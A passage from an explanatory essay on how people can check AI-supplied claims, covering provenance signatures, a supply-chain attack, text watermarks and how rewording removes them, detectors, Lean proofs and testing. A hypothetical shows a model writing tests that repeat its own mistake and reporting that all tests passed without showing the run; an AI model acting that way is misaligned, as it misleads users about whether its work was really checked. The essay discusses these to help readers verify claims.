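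Nikon responded by revoking every certificate it had issued for the feature, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. This also left honest photographers' pictures without a valid certificate. heise online's *Photo news* reports that some checking sites continued to accept the false images. A reader who relies on a signature depends on the signer to protect its key and equipment, and on her own software to detect revoked certificates.

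### Signed build records for software

Software has a similar record. A developer keeps source code in a repository, and a build service turns it into a package. The service can sign a statement that identifies the repository, the builder and the build instructions. The programmer's software checks the signature, and she can set it to accept only packages from a repository she expects.

A signed record of where a package came from would help with made-up package names. Someone who registered a name like huggingface-cli could sign a record for the package, but the record couldn't show that it came from Hugging Face's own repository. A programmer who required packages to come from that repository would reject this one, however many downloads it had.

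She would have had no such protection on 11 May 2026, when attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of JavaScript tools. According to SLSA (2026), the project that sets standards for these records, the attackers submitted a proposed change, and an unsafe setting let their code run with the repository's own privileges. The code planted malicious files in a shared cache of files that builds reuse. When TanStack's release process later loaded the cache, the malicious code stole the temporary credential used for signing and published the packages.

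The malicious packages had valid and accurate records of their origin. The records named the correct builder, repository and instructions because the attack happened inside the legitimate process. Unit 42, a security research team, calls these the first malicious npm packages with valid records of this kind. A programmer who checked whether a package came from TanStack would have correctly found that it did, but would still have installed malware.

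SLSA has a stricter level that requires the build service to prevent builds from interfering with one another or accessing the signing key. SLSA says a service that met this level would have blocked the attack. But even a perfectly isolated build packages whatever is in the source code, including anything malicious.

Another defence is to have someone else build the package from the same source on separate machines and compare the results. If an attacker had tampered with the original build, the two packages would differ, so a match is independent evidence that the build was clean. Malicious code in the source itself would end up in both packages, so comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

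### Watermarks in generated text

Plain text can't carry a signed record, so developers hide a mark in the choice of words. Often several next words would fit equally well. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of "overcast" and "grey" after "The weather today was cold and". Normally a random number determines which word the model uses. With a watermark, a secret key and the last few words determine it, and anyone with the key can later test whether the words fit the resulting pattern.

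A simpler method, KGW, shows why length matters. For each word, a formula based on the previous word divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model leans towards green. If half the vocabulary is green, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the text and *g* the number that are green. A common threshold is a *z* of 4, which unmarked text would reach by chance only about once in 30,000 times. A 200-token passage needs at least 129 green tokens to reach it, and a 20-token one needs 19. If "born on 12 March" is four tokens, its *z* can't exceed 2 even if all four are green.

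Facts are also hard to watermark because a watermark depends on the model choosing between acceptable words, and sometimes only one word is correct, as with "Mathematica" in the title of Newton's *Principia*.

A watermark is also evidence of where the wording came from, which may not be where the claim came from. If someone writes an article from parish records and has Claude translate it, the translation carries a watermark even though a person did the research. If a blogger asks Claude for the historian's birthday and puts the date in their own sentence, the post has no watermark. In both cases, a user who relies on the watermark to tell whether 12 March came from a chatbot could get the wrong answer.

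Published error rates vary widely. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested three watermarking methods on 30 watermarked texts each. In the unedited texts, the detectors missed 70% of KGW watermarks, 83% of Unigram watermarks and 80% of those from an open-source version of SynthID-Text, the Google method on which Claude's watermark is based. After a small model reworded the texts, the detectors missed all the KGW and Unigram watermarks they had previously found, and 98% of the SynthID-Text ones.

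These figures probably understate how well watermarks work. The SynthID detector labelled 80% of the untouched texts "uncertain", so a less cautious setting would have detected more. Google's own version may also do better. Tamim and Khan cite a larger study, WaterPark, in which SynthID detection was 99.8% on clean text and 49.8% after moderate rewording. But a single rewrite by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for every method in that study, so both studies found that rewording removes most marks.

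Stellman's *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (2026) points out that most readers can't yet check for Claude's watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the detector is open only to approved organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. Even a reader with access couldn't use it to check text from another company's model, because that model's watermark would use a different key.

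### Detectors that need no mark

Other programs look for stylistic habits in models' writing, and the best have become very accurate. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared the detector Pangram 4.1 with general-purpose models given a simple prompt. Pangram and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully generated texts. Of 9,687 English texts known to be by people, Pangram wrongly flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram, but the study found that Pangram's competitors did just as well.

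Detection is less accurate on text with mixed origins. When a model had written or edited a text based on a person's ideas, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the model's prose 81% of the time. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), the detector GPTZero rarely labelled a human-written essay "AI", but its false alarms became about ten times as common when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts. Accuracy also varies between detectors. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), Pangram scored 0.98 and GPTZero 0.91, while Originality.ai detected a lot of generated text but also mislabelled more human writing as AI.

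A user checking a claim cares more about who supplied the information than about who chose the words. Desai and colleagues tested something close to this with stories that people had written in their own words from a model's ideas. Fable 5.2 attributed the ideas to a model in 98% of the stories, but Gemini 4 Argon did so in only 30%. A plot gives a detector much more evidence than a birthday does. If a person writes that someone's birthday is 12 March, nothing about the date could reveal that it came from a chatbot.

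Suppose a user thinks there is a 50% chance that a page is generated. She runs a detector that catches 97% of generated text and almost never flags human text. If it finds nothing, the chance that the page is generated falls to about 3%. If she instead has only a watermark check, and a fifth of generated pages carry a readable watermark, finding none lowers the chance to just 44%.

### What the labelling rules add

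Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the output of their generative AI systems in a form that software can detect. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* page gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date for new systems and 2 December 2026 as the deadline for those already on the market. Both dates have passed. CREATe, a copyright research centre, notes that a similar Californian law took effect on 2 August 2026.

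Unmarked text may still be machine-generated, because the EU rules leave large gaps. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, they don't cover source code or very short outputs, and the voluntary code that many companies have signed exempts text under 200 tokens from watermarking. An install command with a made-up package name or a one-line answer about a birthday can therefore go unmarked. The rules also don't require anyone to label material generated before 2 August 2026.

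The machine-readable mark is also separate from a visible label. Publishers must label generated text on matters of public interest unless a competent person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A news article without a label may therefore still be generated. Readers may have some reason to trust its editor, but the missing label doesn't show that a person found the facts.

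Companies that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, a fact-checker who wants to know whether a model wrote a page may have to try each company's detector. Puccetti adds that anyone can modify a model whose parameters are public, which makes watermarks harder to enforce on its output.

None of these rules requires a generated statement to be true or to have a source. A label can warn a reader that a page may repeat what a chatbot wrote, but she still has to find out where the page's claims came from.

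### Tracing an answer to training text

A few developers publish the text their models learned from, so readers can look up a model's answer there. *Dolma* (2024) describes one such collection, of three trillion tokens, and a small model trained on it.

OLMoTrace, a tool built by Liu and colleagues, searches collections like this for the longest stretches of an answer that appear in them word for word. Its index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the collection, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. The software can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the part left to search, which takes about 42 halvings for three trillion positions.

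Suppose an answer gives a historian's full name and says she "was born on 12 March". A match for that phrase alone means very little, because thousands of pages about other people contain it. If a match includes both her name and the date, someone had made the claim before the model was trained, so the model may have repeated it rather than invented it. The user can then judge the page like any other source.

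The match still doesn't prove that the model learned the date from this page. To find out, researchers would have to retrain the model without the page and see whether the answer changed, which is too expensive to do for every question.

An exact search can also miss the real source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. The new names broke the matching stretch into fragments that also appeared in many other files. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

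Tracing may be most useful when it finds nothing. If a search for every form of the historian's name finds no page that mentions her, the model is very unlikely to have learned her birthday, and the date is almost certainly made up.

Users of the leading commercial models can't run such a search, because the companies don't release their training text. Desai and colleagues found that asking the model how well it knows someone is a partial substitute. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly named the author for 92% of stories by writers it said it knew well, and for under 2% of texts by people it said it didn't know at all. The test measured recognition of writing, so the figures don't carry over to birthdays. But if a chatbot says it has never heard of the historian and then gives her birth date, its user has good reason to reject the date.

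### Text from before the models

The 1990 encyclopedia was a useful check because it was too old to have copied a chatbot's answer. Other old text can serve the same purpose, but a date on the page doesn't prove its age. Desai and colleagues had to exclude some web text labelled as from before 2022 because someone had since added generated summaries to it. Dates can also mislead models. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must predate language models because of a date in it. When a model had in fact written that text from a person's ideas, Opus 5.5 judged the prose correctly only 35% of the time. A printed copy in a library, or a capture that an archive made at the time, is much better evidence of age.

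Even if a text is genuinely old, the model may have learned from it, which limits how much support a match between the text and the model's claim can add. Suppose a chatbot gives the year of a minor treaty, and historians' books have the right year for 95% of such treaties. The chatbot repeats the books' year 80% of the time and otherwise makes up a year, which is almost always wrong. Its answer is therefore right about 76% of the time.

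The user finds a scan of a historian's 1911 book, and the year in it matches the chatbot's answer. A made-up year would rarely match, so the chatbot has almost certainly repeated what the books say. The probability that the year is right rises from 76% to about 95%. The remaining doubt is whether the books are right, and the chatbot can't reduce it. If she had opened the book first, the probability would already have been about 95%, and asking the chatbot afterwards would have added nothing.

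The user needs a probability of 98% before she has the year cut into stone, so 95% isn't enough. An ambassador's letter about the signing could raise the probability to 98% if neither the historians nor the chatbot had drawn on it. The letter would need a likelihood ratio of only about 2.6, so even one with a smudged date might be enough.

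## Checks that do not rest on anyone's word

A user can check some claims without relying on anyone's report. If a chatbot claims that 8,051 is 83 times 97, she can multiply the two numbers and get 8,051. If a friend then tells her that this chatbot gets most questions about factors wrong, she has no reason to change her mind, because her belief now rests on the multiplication. By contrast, an ambassador's letter about a treaty helps only if the ambassador wrote down the right date.

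A direct check, such as the multiplication, tests the claim itself and doesn't rely on anyone's word about the answer. The chatbot only supplied candidate factors for her to test, but that was still useful, because finding the factors of a large number takes much longer than multiplying them.

### How a good test replaces the model's record

Passing a test multiplies the odds that a model's candidate is right by a likelihood ratio, as the historian's signature did for the treaty's date. This ratio is the probability that a right candidate passes divided by the probability that a wrong one does. The table assumes that right candidates always pass.

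| Model's success rate | After a test that 30% of wrong candidates pass | After a test that one wrong candidate in a million passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 99.99% |
| 50% | 77% | 99.9999% |
| 90% | 97% | over 99.9999% |

With the stricter test, the model's success rate mainly affects how many candidates the user has to try, so it hardly matters whether the model is usually right or almost always wrong. She still needs to know the model's record if she uses the laxer test.

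### Checking a proof by machine

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) recounts that Leonardo de Moura developed the first version in 2013, as a Microsoft project for proving that code is correct. A check goes like this:

1. Someone writes the statement in Lean's formal language, using definitions from a shared library.
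2. A person or a model writes the proof, often as short commands such as "use induction on *n*".
3. Lean expands the commands into a complete proof, in which every step applies a rule of logic, an axiom or an earlier theorem.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the complete proof and rejects it if any step doesn't follow.

Whether Lean's kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on who found it or how. A faulty command in the second step should produce only a proof that the kernel rejects. A writer can skip a step with a placeholder, but Lean warns about it, and a reader can have Lean list every axiom the proof uses. If the kernel rejects a proof, the statement may still be true.

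An attempted proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture shows what such a check can add. The conjecture, which the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed, implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof in 2019. According to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, they withdrew it after another mathematician found an apparently fatal flaw in one lemma.

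The startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2026. *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (PSI, 2026) says that PSI's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run, and that Lean accepted it. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he hadn't yet understood the proof but believed it because it had a Lean certificate and human experts had gone over and understood it.

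The experts' verdict is testimony, though very good testimony. The certificate is also testimony for anyone who has only read about it, but PSI published the files, so anyone who doubts it can run Lean on them.

### What still needs a human reader

Lean can't tell whether the formal statement means what people wanted to prove. PSI explains the conjecture with a dial wired to on-off switches, whose reading always stays between 0 and 1. In one example, with switches *x*₁ to *x*₄ each worth 0 or 1, the reading is

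0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃.

A switch's influence is the squared change in the reading from flipping it, averaged over all settings. Flipping the fourth switch always moves the dial by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The other three have influences of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Let *v* be the variance of the reading and *d* the largest number of switches that the formula multiplies together, which is two here. According to the conjecture, some switch always has an influence of at least a fixed power of *v*/*d*, however many switches there are.

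The conjecture is hard because its bound must hold however many switches there are. With *n* switches, it is easy to show that one has an influence of at least 4*v*/*n*, but this bound shrinks as *n* grows. If a model wrote a formal version in which the bound could depend on *n*, Lean would accept a correct proof of the easy fact under the conjecture's name. Definitions can also mislead. For non-negative whole numbers, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a statement about subtraction may not mean what it appears to.

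Somebody therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, but can leave the proof to the kernel, which saves a great deal of reading. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading it nonstop at one line per second would take about 201 days.

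A certificate also doesn't make a proof easy to understand. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released in October, only some of them with certificates. One was a Lean-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, on which his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years. She found the accompanying paper impossible to read without AI help.

### Whether relying on a computer makes mathematics empirical

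Knowledge is a priori if its justification doesn't come from experience, and empirical if it does. Philosophers traditionally counted mathematics as a priori, but a computer proof in the 1970s made some of them doubt it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Their computer checked 1,834 cases, which was too much work to do by hand. In 1979, Thomas Tymoczko argued that this proof had brought experiments into mathematics. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reconstructs his argument.

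1. A traditional proof convinces people, they can survey it (go through it themselves), and they can write it out in a formal language.
2. Nobody could survey the four-colour proof in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians accept the part they can't survey because they trust the computer, and that trust depends on empirical facts about machines.
4. They therefore know the theorem partly by experiment, with an experiment's risk of error.

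Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. A good mathematician's proof doesn't become a new kind of proof when someone can't follow it. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker thought that even calculation by hand has an empirical side, so computers changed nothing fundamental. Dag Prawitz agreed with Tymoczko that people know a theorem proved by computer only empirically, but added that a computer's report of a proof can be more trustworthy than a person's.

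Tyler Burge took up the question in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998), comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician who uses a lemma she proved yesterday relies on her memory, but she isn't doing an experiment on her brain. The reasoning she remembers justifies her belief, unless she has reason to think she has misremembered. Burge thought Appel and Haken could rely on their program in the same way, much as his acceptance principle lets a hearer rely on what people tell her. Evidence of a malfunction would have defeated their justification, but they didn't need a premise about how reliable computers are.

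Burge later changed his mind about testimony, which makes this position harder to hold in its pure form. As Begby explains in *Cognition through Understanding*, he did so because he came to think that the fact that someone has spoken is itself part of the hearer's justification. The appearance of "no errors" on a screen seems to contribute to justification in the same way. Wong, drawing on Burge, would reply that experience only gives people access to the proof, which still supplies the justification.

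In *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, Duede and Davey apply Burge's argument to language models. Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing at each stage because it followed the method they would have used. Nobody can follow a language model's workings in this way, so its bare claim to have proved something gives at most the kind of support a good track record gives. If the model also writes out a formal proof, a checker whose method people understand can check it. Duede and Davey conclude that people can then know the theorem a priori, even if the proof is too long for anyone to read.

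A user can reduce the risk of a computer error without settling this dispute, by running the check on another machine or with a separately written checker. Paulson (2023), in *When is a computer proof a proof?*, also warns against confusing a machine-checked proof with a large number of successful calculations. Extensive calculations have long suggested that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but nobody has accepted them as a proof.

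### Running code

Most software tests run a program on some inputs and compare its outputs with what they should be. If a program fails on one input in 1,000, there is about a 90% chance that 100 random inputs will all work. A programmer would need to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

A program can also run without errors and calculate the wrong thing. Suppose a user asks a chatbot what day of the week it was on 7 June 1494, when Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas. The chatbot writes a short Python program, runs it and gets Thursday. Anyone who reruns the program will also get Thursday, but that day was a Saturday. Python's standard date library applies the Gregorian calendar to every year, but Spain and Portugal used the older Julian calendar until 1582.

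### Measuring in the world

A cook who doubts a language model's claim that water boils at about 95 °C in Denver can put a thermometer in the pan. The thermometer may be faulty, but she can test it in melting ice, and its reading doesn't depend on the model's claim.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes a much harder case. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five target proteins. Specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and helped choose which candidates to test in the laboratory. The tests found binding in 35 of 322 designs (10.9%), according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. They gave researchers good reason to believe that those 35 designs bind, where before there had been little reason to believe it of any particular design, and the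 287 failures didn't weaken that reason much.

If a test gives false alarms, the chance that a positive result is correct depends partly on how many of the tested designs really bind. Suppose 10% do, and the test detects 90% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. A design that tests positive then has about an 83% chance of really binding. A second positive result, from a test with the same error rates and independent errors, would raise this to over 99%.

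A laboratory result also supports only what the laboratory measured. A protein that binds its target isn't necessarily a safe or effective medicine. In another experiment, the models rewrote parts of antibodies, and 66% to 70% of the new versions bound their targets. Those versions started from proteins that already worked, so the success rate is weak evidence that the models can design a binder from scratch.

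OpenAI also reported that 43.7% of designs from its newest internal model succeeded on a computer benchmark, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, a specialised protein model. 凤凰网 notes that no laboratory has confirmed this result. The benchmark uses another program to score the designs, and a protein that scores well can still fail in a test tube.

### Scoring forecasts after the event

Nobody can look up the result of next month's election, so a forecaster can't have copied the answer. After the election, anyone can compare the result with the forecast probability and calculate an error score such as the Brier score. An 80% forecast that a candidate will win scores 0.04 if the candidate wins and 0.64 if the candidate loses.

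In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, compared with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Two equally good teams would differ by at least 0.26 points by chance about 94% of the time. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot, and a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so adding weaker forecasters made the bots' team worse.

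Contests like this are a better test of a forecaster than of a single forecast. A forecast of 80% is compatible with the event happening or not happening, so only a long series of forecasts can show whether the forecaster is calibrated. The score gives a user a record of reliability that doesn't depend on the forecaster's word, but it comes too late for any decision she had to make before the event. Somebody also has to decide what happened, usually from news reports or official figures, and may get it wrong or find that the question was ambiguous.

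### When the model writes the test

A direct check loses its value if the model's mistake also affects the test. Suppose the user asks the chatbot to test its weekday program. The chatbot writes the first test below, and she writes the second.

```python
from datetime import date

def weekday(year, month, day):
    return date(year, month, day).strftime("%A")

assert weekday(1494, 6, 7) == "Thursday"   # the model's test
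assert weekday(1492, 10, 12) == "Friday"   # the user's test
```

The model's test passes because the model worked out the expected answer with the same wrong calendar as the program. The user takes her expected answer from Columbus's journal, which records that his crew sighted land on Friday, 12 October 1492. The program returns Wednesday, so her test fails and exposes the mistake. The journal is also testimony about the weekday, but it was written independently of the program's code.

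The model could also have spoiled the check by choosing the wrong data. If it had compared twenty dates from the twentieth century with printed Spanish calendars, every test would have passed, because Spain was using the Gregorian calendar by then. If it had reported that all tests passed, without showing the run, the user would have had to take its word for it.

Suppose half of a model's programs are correct and these always pass. If a separately written test catches all but 5% of the faulty ones, a program that passes has a 95% chance of being correct. Now suppose the model writes the test, and for 40% of its faulty programs the test repeats the misunderstanding that caused the fault. Then 43% of faulty programs pass, and a program that passes has only a 70% chance of being correct. More tests from the same model won't help if they all repeat the same misunderstanding.

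In their study of correlated errors, Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model grading other models gave too much credit to less accurate ones, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The protein experiment avoided this problem because whether a protein stuck to its target did not depend on what GPT-6.2 said about it. But the 10.9% success rate is for designs that specialised models had helped to select, and GPT-6.2's unselected designs might have done worse.

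### Claims that nobody can afford to check

No one can repeat the signing of the Treaty of Tordesillas in a laboratory. Specialists can test the age of the parchment and ink, but a genuine old document can still contain a wrong date. The local historian's birthday is harder to check, because even the birth register only records what someone told a clerk. If a chatbot describes what she was thinking as she finished her pamphlet, and she never told anyone, no text or test could confirm the description.

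Medical forecasts can in principle be checked, but rarely before the patient has to act on them. Suppose a chatbot tells a patient that he has a 70% chance of living another five years. He can't wait five years before choosing a treatment, and either outcome would be consistent with a 70% chance. A hospital could follow 200 similar patients and find that 140 survived, which would support the figure to within about six percentage points. But the patient would then be relying on the hospital's word, and on its judgement that those patients were similar to him.

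Sometimes a user can check a consequence of the claim instead. If a chatbot gives a date and weekday for a minor treaty, she can check whether they match in the right calendar. A date and weekday made up separately would match about one time in seven, so a match has a likelihood ratio of up to 7. If the model made up the date and calculated the weekday from it, they would match anyway, and the ratio would be close to 1.

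### Whether an explanation helps

A user who can't test a claim may ask the chatbot for its reasons. If the reasons are steps she can follow herself, as in a calculation, she can check the claim by working through them. If they are further factual claims, she has to check those too.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 participants hard factual questions along with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

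| What came with Theta's answer | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants often accepted wrong answers, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made them more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Links made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, although participants clicked one only about a quarter of the time. If half of Theta's answers were right, participants would have got 44.5% of the questions right with the answer alone, 47.7% with an explanation and 52.6% with links.

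The researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and also why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph for each, so the mere existence of an explanation is little reason to believe an answer. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. At those rates, finding no contradiction would raise the probability that an answer is right from 50% to only about 57%. The explanations date from the summer of 2024, and newer models may contradict themselves less often, which would make the absence of a contradiction even weaker evidence.

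Reading an explanation closely can still expose a mistake. When asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, Theta wrongly answered yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. A participant who divided the first figure by the second would have got about half, not more than two thirds. She could have done the division without taking anyone's word, but she would still have needed census data to check the two populations.
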